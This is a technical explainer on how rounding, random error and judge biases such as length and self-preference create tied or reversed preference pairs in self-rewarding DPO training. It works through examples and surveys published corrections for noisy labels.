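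The proof assumes that the judge applies the same cut-offs to both answers, but the cut-offs don't have to be evenly spaced. It therefore also covers judges that rarely use the ends of the scale or give round numbers more often than others. A judge with a higher cut-off for a 5 on short answers than on long ones can reverse a pair, but the cause is then bias, not rounding.

The argument also covers noisy ratings, because the cut-offs then apply to $q+b+e$ instead of $q$. Rounding can turn two different noisy values into a tie, but it can't reverse their order. So any pair that is reversed in whole-number ratings would also be reversed on a continuous scale with the same errors.

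### Criteria that earn separate points

Adding up points for separate criteria can break this rule. Suppose two criteria each earn a point only when an answer meets them fully. Answer A meets both to a degree of 0.9 and scores 0. Answer B meets one fully and the other to a degree of 0.1, so it scores 1. A's degrees add up to 1.8 and B's to 1.1. B still becomes the chosen answer, even though the judge made no mistake on either criterion.

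Each criterion has its own cut-off, so the proof applies to each one separately but not to the sum. If A were at least as good as B on every criterion, it would earn at least as many points, so a reversal requires each answer to be better than the other on at least one criterion. Yazdani and colleagues prove a related result for noisy verdicts. If the chance of passing each criterion rises with one shared quality, so does the expected number of points.

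Strict pass marks make such reversals more common. Suppose answers meet two criteria to independent degrees, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each criterion earns a point at 0.5, adding the points reverses about 3% of the pairs with different scores. If each requires 0.9, it reverses about 13%. These figures assume that partial success has value. If the criterion is whether a program runs, a program that almost runs may have no value, in which case B is the better answer.

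The additive prompt that Yuan and colleagues used is less exposed to this problem, because most of its points describe increasing degrees of helpfulness. The one exception in the full wording, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reprints, is the fourth point. It requires an AI assistant's perspective, while an answer can earn the third point even if it reads like a blog post or a search result. A thorough answer in the style of a blog could therefore stop at 3 while a plainer one in an assistant's voice gets a 4. The pair would be reversed only for someone who doesn't count style as part of quality.

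#### When equal weights don't count equally

A similar reversal can happen without pass marks. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge answer yes or no to each criterion and used its confidence in "yes" as the score. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. For one judge, Mistral-7B, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

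If three criteria with the same official weight have gains of 13, 13 and 31, all within about one standard deviation of that average, an answer that meets the first two gains 26. It loses to an answer that meets only the third, which gains 31. In Fan and colleagues' data, the judge ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the other answer.

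Converting the confidence scores to yes-or-no verdicts gives every "yes" the same value, which creates many ties. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 31.4%. That measure counts both ties and reversals as failures, so the fall doesn't show that the verdicts reversed more pairs.

### Random error, worked by hand

This example returns to a single overall quality, but the judge's ratings now vary. Answer A has a quality of 4.3 and answer B has a quality of 4.1. Each rating has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

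A gets a 5 if its error is at least +0.2 (0.4 standard deviations), and B gets a 5 if its error is at least +0.4 (0.8 standard deviations). The same calculation at the 3.5 cut-off gives the remaining probabilities.

| Score | Answer A (4.3) | Answer B (4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.5% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 67.3% |
| 3 or lower | 5.5% | 11.5% |

The pair is correct if A gets a 5 and B gets less, or if A gets a 4 and B gets 3 or lower. It is reversed if those scores are swapped. Cases where the answers get different scores of 3 or lower are too rare to matter here.

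$$
P(\text{correct}) \approx 0.345 \times 0.788 + 0.601 \times 0.115 \approx 0.34
$$

$$
P(\text{reversed}) \approx 0.212 \times 0.655 + 0.673 \times 0.055 \approx 0.18
$$

The other 48% of attempts end in a tie.

On a continuous scale, only the difference between the two noisy values matters. It has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, because both errors contribute. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations,

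$$
P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.71}\right) = \Phi(0.28) \approx 0.61
$$

and the other 39% of pairs are reversed.

The whole-number scale produces fewer pairs than the continuous scale, but a slightly smaller share of them are reversed (34% compared with 39%). The continuous scale still produces more net signal, meaning correct pairs minus reversed ones, with 22 per 100 attempts compared with 16.

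Rounding never flips the order of two scores, so of the 48 ties per 100 attempts, the continuous scale would order 27 correctly and reverse 21. Pairs built from those continuous scores would be correct 56% of the time. The extra pairs that Girrbach and colleagues' judges produced on a ten-point scale were about as unreliable, at roughly 53% correct.

#### Steady and unsteady judges

How much rounding hurts depends on the size of the random error. The table shows results per 100 attempts, with the qualities kept at 4.3 and 4.1.

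| Random error | Whole numbers: correct | Reversed | Tied | Net | Continuous: correct | Reversed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 2 | 82 | 14 | 76 | 24 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 18 | 48 | 16 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 39 | 29 | 33 | 10 | 56 | 44 | 11 |

As in the earlier comparison of rounding and random error, rounding does far more harm with a steady judge than with an unsteady one. Some random error even helps with the whole-number scale, because without it these two answers would always tie.

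Whole-number pairs are cleaner because rounding tends to discard the closest calls, since two noisy values usually need to be some distance apart to fall on different sides of a cut-off. A continuous scale can get the same benefit by requiring a minimum difference. With an error of 0.5, a minimum of about 0.48 points keeps as many pairs as whole numbers do and reverses 33% of them, compared with 34% for whole numbers.

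A larger difference in quality makes both reversals and ties less likely. If B's quality were 3.3 instead of 4.1, only 2% of attempts would produce a reversed whole-number pair and 24% would tie. People also tend to call fewer ties when two chatbots are further apart. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.575 between that distance and the frequency of ties in data from Chatbot Arena. Ties become more common near the maximum score. If both answers improved by 0.9 points, to 5.2 and 5.0, the gap between them would still be 0.2 points, but 79% of attempts would tie.

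### A check against a published formula

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive a formula for how often judge errors in GRPO put an answer on the wrong side of its group's average. If its true distance from the average is $\Delta$, the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the group has $G$ answers, then

$$
P(\text{correct side}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)
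$$

Two answers with qualities 4.3 and 4.1 are each 0.1 from their average. With a rating error of 0.5, the formula gives the better answer a $\Phi(0.1/0.354)$, or 61%, chance of being rated above the average. This matches the continuous calculation, as it should, because an answer is rated above the average of two exactly when it is rated above the other. The formula doesn't include rounding, so it can't be used to check the 48% tie rate.

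For larger groups, Zheng and colleagues compare the variance of true quality within the group with the variance of the judge's error. In groups of eight, an answer one standard deviation from the average is rated on the correct side of the average 78% of the time if the quality variance is half the error variance, 86% if the two are equal, and 98% if the quality variance is four times as large. Most answers are closer to the average and are rated on the correct side less often.

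Zheng and colleagues warn that real errors are neither independent nor bell-shaped. Correlated errors aren't always harmful, because an error that adds the same amount to every answer cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. Errors that consistently favour one answer over another are harmful.

### Errors that come back at every rating

Arbuzov gives the variance that remains in an error after averaging $k$ ratings:

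$$
\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]
$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in one rating and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in different ratings. When $\rho$ is zero, averaging three ratings reduces an error of 0.5 to about 0.29. When $\rho$ is one, averaging doesn't reduce the error. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. In self-rewarding training, one model gives all the ratings, so the errors caused by its fixed preferences have a $\rho$ of one.

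#### A liking for length

Suppose the judge adds 0.4 points to the longer answer, which is B. B's quality is 4.1, but the judge rates it as if it were 4.5, above A's 4.3. With a random error of 0.5, ratings on a continuous scale now reverse the pair in 61% of attempts. Whole-number ratings reverse it in 35% of attempts, order it correctly in 19% and tie in 46%. Ties produce no pair, so about two thirds of the pairs built from whole-number ratings are reversed.

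More ratings make this worse, because the average of B's ratings settles at a higher value than the average of A's. With enough ratings, the procedure reverses the pair every time.

A bias towards longer answers reverses a pair's average order only when the worse answer is longer and the bias is larger than the true gap. If the better answer is longer, the same bias makes the correct order more likely. In the earlier example, where quality had a standard deviation of about 0.31 among answers to one prompt, the true gap is less than 0.4 points in 64% of pairs. If every pair has a clearly longer answer and length is unrelated to quality, a 0.4-point bonus for the longer answer reverses the average order of about a third of all pairs.

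Random reversals don't consistently favor any one trait, so their effects on training partly cancel across prompts. A bias for length favors the longer answer in many pairs, so the model can learn to write longer answers in general. Answer length doubled in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with this, although they didn't isolate the cause.

Length bias can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant length bias in every reward model it tested. An older model scored long answers higher, but some newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

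#### A liking for its own answers

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured whether judges favour their own output, using criteria that a program can check. On programming problems, eight of twelve judges were significantly more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 made few errors overall, but was about 20 times as likely to make this error on its own code. In a separate test on following instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

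Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge often errs on the hard questions it answered badly itself. The paper therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability.

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes all the answers to a prompt and rates them. If it gave everything it wrote the same bonus, all the scores would rise together, which can cause ties near the maximum but not reversals. Pairs would also tend to be lost if the model overlooked its typical mistakes, because a flawed answer would then get the same score as a sound one. Reversals become likely when some answers are more typical of the model's style than others and the model scores them higher for it. Pombal and colleagues compared different models,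 so their results don't show how strong that effect is among one model's answers.

#### Errors tied to the wording

An error can also be specific to one text rather than reflect a general preference. Zheng and colleagues wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording, order or format but not the content. Three judges scored the versions from 1 to 10 with random sampling switched off.

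Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text the same score, but its scores differed between versions of the same plan. For two-person plans, the standard deviation across versions was about 0.5 points for medium-quality plans and 0.8 for high-quality ones. Reordering the sections about each traveller raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Across all three judges, rewording a medium- or high-quality plan caused 1.6 to 2.7 times as much variance as rating the same text again, depending on group size.

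A rating error caused by an answer's phrasing can reverse a pair just as a random error can, but rating the same text repeatedly doesn't reveal or reduce it. A judge can therefore give the same ratings every time and still rank two answers by their phrasing. Travel plans for several people may make the problem worse, because the judge has to weigh the travellers' conflicting wishes as well as the quality of the plan.

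### What choosing the highest and lowest scores does

So far the two answers have been fixed in advance. Pairing the highest-scored of several answers with the lowest-scored tends to select answers that really differ in quality, but also answers whose rating errors happened to be large and in opposite directions.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the formulas for selecting the best-scored of several candidates. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $h^2$ their reliability, then the selected candidate exceeds the average as follows:

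$$
\text{score advantage} = \kappa_N\,\sigma_s, \qquad \text{true advantage} = h^2\,\kappa_N\,\sigma_s
$$

The constant $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws. The lowest-scored answer is expected to fall as far below the mean as the highest is above it, so the expected gap between them is twice that distance.

If quality within a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.31 and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the unrounded scores have a standard deviation of 0.59 and a reliability of 0.27.

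| Pair | Gap in scores | True gap in favour of the chosen answer | Gap due to error | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 68% |
| Highest and lowest of four | 1.21 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 80% |
| Highest and lowest of eight | 1.67 | 0.46 | 1.21 | 88% |

The true gap and the error grow by the same factor, so nearly three quarters of the score gap is still error. But the order becomes more reliable, because a larger score gap is stronger evidence of a real difference. Whole-number scores weaken this benefit, because the program must choose arbitrarily when several answers tie for the top or bottom score.

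Hu and Tang tested the formulas on models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate was 1–51% of its measured advantage. Across nine settings and several sizes of question set, the bell-curve formula's estimate of this share was off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The formula overestimated the share when a few candidates were far worse than the rest.

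*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general guarantee for pairs of the best and worst answers. If the judge's probability that one answer beats another is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the label is correct with a probability of at least $1-2\epsilon$ as the number of answers grows without limit. For example, an error of at most 0.1 would guarantee a probability of at least 80%. But the error bound must hold for every possible pair, including those with the unusual answers that the judge is most likely to misjudge, and a large sample contains more of these answers.

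How often extreme errors occur therefore matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting answers with ever higher scores yields ever better answers if very large errors are rare enough, errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. It contrasts these errors with "heavy-tailed" ones, where very large errors are more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that choosing the best of $n$ answers avoids severe collapse for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. A scale from 0 to 5 rules out huge errors in the score, but a bad answer that wrongly gets a 5 can still tie with the best answers and be selected if the tie is broken arbitrarily.

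Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of four answers also preserves bias in the scores. If length raises the score, the highest-scored answer tends to be long and the lowest-scored one short, so this selection widens the difference in length as well as the difference in quality.

Sampling more answers hasn't always helped. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to pair the highest- and lowest-scored of 5 to 200 answers. None of their four models improved steadily as the number of answers grew, and rejecting an answer about two standard deviations below the average score worked better than rejecting the lowest. They suspect overfitting, because the pairs with the most extreme scores had the lowest training loss. The result therefore isn't evidence that those pairs were reversed.

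### Conditions and outcomes

The table applies the model to pairs fixed in advance, with the better answer first. The percentages are for one rating per answer and a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. One row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Condition | Whole numbers from 0 to 5 | Continuous scale |
|---|---|---|
| One overall quality, no error | Correct or tied, never reversed | Always correct |
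| Separate criteria with pass marks, no error | Correct, tied or reversed | Always correct if the scores give partial credit |
| Same bonus for both answers, no random error | More ties near 5, never reversed | Always correct |
| Random error, 4.3 against 4.1 | 34% correct, 18% reversed, 48% tied | 61% correct, 39% reversed |
| Random error, 4.3 against 3.3 | 74% correct, 2% reversed, 24% tied | 92% correct, 8% reversed |
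| Random error, 5.2 against 5.0 | 15% correct, 7% reversed, 79% tied | 61% correct, 39% reversed, if the scale has no maximum |
| Random error, 4.3 against 4.1, bonus of 0.4 for the worse answer | 19% correct, 35% reversed, 46% tied | 39% correct, 61% reversed |
| The same bonus, average of unlimited ratings | Always reversed | Always reversed |

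## How much does training suffer from reversed pairs, and how much from lost ones?

A lost pair leaves the model with one fewer example to learn from. A reversed pair usually does more harm, because it trains the model towards the worse answer and cancels part of the effect of the correct pairs. How much more harm it does depends on whether the reversals are random and on which pairs are lost.

### Random reversals

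Suppose a random share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs has the wrong label. At the first DPO update, every pair has the same gradient factor. If a correct pair pushes the model towards better answers by an amount $g$, a reversed pair pushes it away by the same amount, and the average push is

$$
(1-\varepsilon)g - \varepsilon g = (1-2\varepsilon)g
$$

With 10% of pairs reversed, 80% of the signal remains. At 50% the labels are coin flips and nothing remains.

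Each pair also pushes the model in a direction specific to its topic and wording. Over $n$ pairs, the common push towards better answers adds up to $n(1-2\varepsilon)g$, while the pair-specific pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. If these pair-specific pushes are the main source of noise, $n$ pairs with random reversals train the model about as well as $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ correct pairs.

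| Pairs reversed at random | Average signal left | Random loss of pairs with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 19% |
| 10% | 80% | 36% |
| 20% | 60% | 64% |
| 30% | 40% | 84% |
| 40% | 20% | 96% |

By this measure, whole-number scores did no harm in the earlier example of two close answers and a judge with a random error of 0.5. Whole numbers and a continuous scale both gave the equivalent of about 5 correct pairs per 100 attempts, although the continuous scale kept nearly twice as many pairs. With a random error of 0.2, whole numbers gave the equivalent of only about 11 correct pairs, compared with about 27 for the continuous scale.

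Reversed pairs gain influence relative to correct ones as the model learns. When the model ranks a pair correctly with probability $p$, a correct label scales the gradient by $1-p$ and a reversed label scales it by $p$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed, the two effects cancel on average at $p = 1-\varepsilon$, so with 20% reversals the model settles at 80% confidence.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive a more general result that also covers pairs on which error-free labels would disagree. If a share $\eta$ of those labels prefers answer A, and reversals are random, the share $q$ that prefers A in the actual data satisfies

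$$
q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)
$$

If a fraction $q$ of labels prefer answer A, DPO learns a reward gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If 90% of error-free labels prefer A and 20% of labels are wrong, $q$ is 0.74 and the gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, still in A's favor. With enough data, randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels weakens a preference but doesn't change which answer is preferred.

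### Reversals that follow a pattern

A judge's errors are rarely spread evenly across pairs. Each pair's signal shrinks according to its own reversal rate, and if that rate exceeds 50%, the signal changes sign and the model learns the wrong order.

A preference for length can reverse many pairs in the same direction. In the earlier example of a 0.4-point bonus for the longer answer, about 65% of the whole-number pairs are reversed when the worse answer is longer, compared with about 12% when the better answer is longer. If both cases are equally common, the chosen answer is the better one in 63% of pairs and the longer one in 77%. Subtracting the share of pairs where the chosen answer is worse from the share where it is better gives a signal of 0.26 for quality. The same calculation for length gives 0.55, so the labels track length about twice as strongly as quality. More pairs of the same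 kind would only strengthen the model's preference for longer answers.

The overall reversal rate overstates the damage when most reversals are between close answers, because the wrongly chosen answer is then almost as good as the other. Suppose half of the pairs differ by 1 point and are reversed 3% of the time, while the other half differ by 0.2 points and are reversed 35% of the time. The overall rate is 19%. If both halves had that rate, reversals would cut the average quality advantage of the chosen answer to 62% of its error-free value. Because the reversals are concentrated on close pairs, 83% remains.

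### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If the reversal rate is known, DPO's loss can be corrected for it. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss for a pair as labelled, and $\ell'$ the loss with the two answers swapped. The corrected loss, known as rDPO, is

$$
\tilde{\ell} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}
$$

In the first section's example, where the model already favoured the chosen answer somewhat, the ordinary loss was 0.47. It would be 0.97 with the answers swapped. At a reversal rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.14 if it is wrong. The average of these, weighted by 80% and 20%, is 0.47, the same as the ordinary loss from an error-free label.

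The correction restores the average but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. At the first update, it multiplies every gradient by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and also magnifies the pair-specific noise.

Another approach, cDPO, softens the labels by training on $(1-\varepsilon)\ell + \varepsilon\ell'$, so the model never becomes very confident about any pair. Random reversals have already shrunk the preference by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and softening shrinks it by the same factor again rather than undoing the errors.

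Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace DPO's logarithmic loss with one that doesn't require the reversal rate. Their sigmoid loss for a pair and its loss with the answers swapped always add up to 1. With random reversals, the average loss is therefore

$$
(1-\varepsilon)\ell + \varepsilon(1-\ell) = (1-2\varepsilon)\ell + \varepsilon
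$$

If every pair has the same chance of a wrong label, reversals provably rescale the loss and add a constant without changing which model minimises it. But Nishimori and colleagues point out that real labels are more often wrong when two answers are similar.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Nishimori and colleagues tested these losses by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of 20,000 pairs and training Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the resulting data. They used two preference datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent.

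| Loss | HH, none swapped | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, none swapped | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Softened labels (cDPO) | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Corrected loss (rDPO) | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

Swapping 40% of the pairs lowered ordinary DPO's win rate by only about five points, although it removes four fifths of the average signal. Part of the win rate came from supervised training before DPO, so the drop doesn't show how much of DPO's own benefit was lost. The corrected loss made almost no difference, even though the researchers gave it the true reversal rate. The sigmoid loss did better, but on UltraFeedback it was already three points ahead with no pairs swapped, so only part of its lead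 comes from being less sensitive to swapped pairs.

Qu and colleagues got a much better result from the corrected loss. They trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue with 20–40% of labels swapped, and GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same data. On summaries with 30% of labels swapped, the model trained with the corrected loss won 54% of comparisons and lost about 13%. Models trained with softened labels lost more often than they won in every setting. The two studies used different models, data and training settings, and neither isolates the reason their results conflict.

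Qu and colleagues also trained a small network to assign each pair a weight. The training signal was whether the language model still ranked two answers the same way after the prompt was translated into Chinese and back. On summaries with 20% of labels swapped, correct pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and reversed pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40% swapped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct pairs from reversed ones.

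#### Shifted labels and random labels

Mild label errors and arbitrary ones can have very different effects. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on human comparisons with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). They corrupted some labels in one of two ways, then measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

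A "shift" moved a label one level up or down at random, so it could create or break a tie but couldn't reverse a preference. For example, +1 could become 0 or +2, but not −1. The other method replaced the label with any of the seven levels at random, which reversed a preference three times in seven.

| Labels corrupted | Accuracy, shifted labels | Accuracy, random labels | Preferences reversed by random labels |
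|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 43% |

Shifting half of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.014. That is well within the variation between runs, since shifting every label gave a slightly higher score than shifting none. Randomizing half of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.086. This halves the average signal, but the model's advantage over guessing fell by only a quarter, from 0.343 to 0.257.

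The contrast fits the idea that errors in the strength of a preference matter far less than errors in its direction. But it doesn't directly test the effect of losing pairs, because this reward model also learns from labels of 0, while self-rewarding training drops ties. Random shifts up or down also differ from the errors of a judge that always favours the same trait.

#### Error rates that vary

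Even the uncorrupted labels in such experiments contain errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an error-detection tool to estimate the share of doubtful labels in public preference datasets, and found 6% for UltraFeedback and 39% for HH. If 39% of HH's labels were truly reversed, the dataset would start with only 22% of its possible signal, which is hard to reconcile with how well models learn from it. Many of the flagged labels may reflect differences in taste rather than errors.

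The newest work, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), estimates a separate error rate for each answer instead of assuming one rate for all the data. It estimates these rates from a small set of labels known to be correct and inserts them into a corrected loss like the one above. Its labels mark single answers as good or bad, and the label errors are artificial but more likely on some answers than others.

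On the HelpSteer dataset, the reward model trained with answer-specific correction explained 34% of the variation in the correct labels. With a single error rate for all answers, it explained only 10%, and without any correction it did worse than always predicting the average. The answer-specific correction also improved language models trained with these rewards. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a safety test, with this correction and 0.665 without correction.

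Correcting for uneven errors can therefore help far more than correcting for their average rate. But this method needs correct labels, and the only obvious source of them in self-rewarding training is the human-written examples it starts with.

### Which lost pairs would have helped?

Ties remove certain kinds of pair, and generating more prompts doesn't bring those kinds back if the judge keeps tying them. If ties removed pairs at random, a developer could replace the lost pairs by generating more prompts.

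He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested which pairs are most useful by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different selections. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored the answers from 0 to 9. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model did 9.35 points better when trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 than on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. The score gaps were matched, so pairs scored 9 and 7, for example, were more useful than pairs scored 3 and 1.

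The score gap within a pair mattered too. Pairs two or three points apart beat pairs one point apart by 1.29 points on average, and beat pairs at least four points apart by 5.42. Prompts whose answers had similar scores also trained better than prompts whose answers had widely spread scores, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

A 0-to-5 scale needn't lose the best of these pairs. A gap of two points out of 9 converts proportionally to 1.1 points out of 5, which is too wide for rounding to create a tie. Rounding would tie only some of the pairs one point apart, which were slightly less useful. But a lenient judge that gives 5 to both the 9 and the 7 would tie the high-scoring pairs that trained best in this study.

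In the experiments by He and colleagues, a separate judge scored the answers, and half of the answers came from other models. A high-scoring chosen answer may therefore have helped partly because a stronger model wrote it. In self-rewarding training, all the answers come from the model itself, so the benefit could be smaller.

#### High scores with a small gap

Xiao and colleagues got a different result for pairs of high-scoring answers with similar scores. They sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a continuous reward model and picked seven from each prompt's distribution: the highest, the lowest, the average, and those one and two standard deviations above and below the average. These seven answers form 21 types of pair, and they trained each of four starting models separately on each type.

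Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best when trained on pairs that matched an answer scoring two standard deviations above the average with one scoring two below, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected answer instead scored one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was 34.63%. In a similar case, the training loss hardly fell, as if the model couldn't learn what distinguished the answers. No type of pair made any model worse than it was before DPO.

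The two studies are compatible if a good pair needs both a strong chosen answer and a clear gap between it and the rejected one. How much a ceiling harms training then depends on what causes it. If four answers all get a 5 because they are almost equally good, the model would have learned little from the lost pairs. If a lenient judge gives the same score to answers that really differ by one or two points, training loses some of its best examples.

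### When the trained model becomes the next judge

In all the experiments so far, the labels came from outside the model and stayed fixed. In self-rewarding training, errors in one round can affect the labels in the next. Random reversals reduce how much the next model improves. A consistent bias can grow, because the model learns to produce the favoured trait and may also learn to reward it.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this loop in real self-rewarding runs, without adding errors. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and written scores worked badly at that size, with performance falling after the first round. The team therefore ranked answers by the log-ratio from the DPO loss, with the initial model as the reference. This ranking rarely produces ties. It also passes errors on directly, because DPO raises the log-ratio of whichever answer the ranking marks as chosen.

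CREAM has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five answers to each prompt. The agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau ($\tau$) and averaged over all prompts, gives a consistency rate $C$, which then softens every label:

$$
C = \frac{1+\tau}{2}, \qquad \text{loss} = C\,\ell + (1-C)\,\ell'
$$

This is cDPO with $1-C$ as the assumed reversal rate. At the first update, the average signal is $2C-1$, which equals $\tau$.

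The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five sets of questions about science, everyday reasoning and mathematics, before preference training and after each of two rounds.

| Source of labels | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own ranking | 80.2 → 81.0 → 80.7 | 49.4 → 48.0 → 40.1 |
| Own ranking, softened by a hand-picked constant | 80.2 → 80.9 → 81.3 | 49.4 → 48.2 → 50.0 |
| Own ranking, softened by CREAM | 80.2 → 81.7 → 83.4 | 49.4 → 48.8 → 50.5 |
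| External reward model with access to correct answers | 80.2 → 83.1 → 82.1 | 49.4 → 58.9 → 59.4 |

Llama 2 lost more than nine points when it trained on its own rankings and gained ten with better labels, so poor labels in a real run can make a model worse, not just slow its training. The loss grew from about one point in the first round to eight in the second. Softening the labels prevented this loss, but almost any amount of softening would have been enough for Llama 2, since the hand-picked constant worked nearly as well as CREAM. For Llama 3, measuring the consistency rate added about two points.

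Without softened labels, successive Llama 3 models had consistency rates of 0.39 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from unrelated rankings. With CREAM, which softens the labels, the rates were 0.73 and 0.92. Some of that rise may occur because softer labels change the model less, so it ranks answers more like its predecessor.

The method uses one average rate for all pairs, so it softens the label of a clear-cut pair as much as that of a doubtful one. It also misses biases that the two models share. If both are biased toward longer responses, their rankings agree and the biased labels keep their full strength.

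#### Training only on agreed pairs

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in real runs with written scores. On newly generated pairs, the order given by Mistral-7B's scores disagreed with the order given by its log-ratios 49.5% of the time in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third. If the errors in the two orderings were independent, 50% disagreement would mean that at least one ordering was no better than chance.

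The new judge and the log-ratios also disagreed on 48–50% of the pairs from the previous round. DPO had already fitted the log-ratios to those pairs' labels, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the new judge was mostly contradicting the old one. They suggest that the earlier labels were inaccurate, and that the model's judging may not have improved as expected because the training did not supervise it directly.

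The proposed remedy, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, picks two of the model's four answers at random and leaves them unlabelled. At each training step, the model compares them directly, using two prompts and both orders of the answers. A second judgment is computed from the log-ratios. An extra loss term trains the model to make the two judgments consistent and confident. DPO uses the pair only if the two judgments already agree.

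This filter loses more pairs so that fewer are reversed. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the two verdicts agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the agreed labels are correct. Discarding the other 42% of pairs would be well worth it, because by the earlier measure, 100 pairs labelled by one verdict are worth about 16 correct pairs, while the 58 agreed pairs are worth about 28.

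The benefit shrinks if both verdicts are wrong in the same way, and training them to agree could make this more likely. Zhou and colleagues subtract a length penalty from both verdicts to limit one such error, a bias toward longer responses.

The reported improvement in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 14% after three rounds, ahead of ordinary self-rewarding training. This improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone, because the method also compares answers directly instead of scoring them one at a time, updates the labels throughout training and penalises length.

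## Can averaging or probabilities recover the differences that whole numbers hide?

Averaging several whole-number ratings can separate two answers that tie on a single rating, but only if the ratings vary. If two answers have qualities of 4.3 and 4.1, a judge with no random error gives both a 4 every time, so their averages stay equal.

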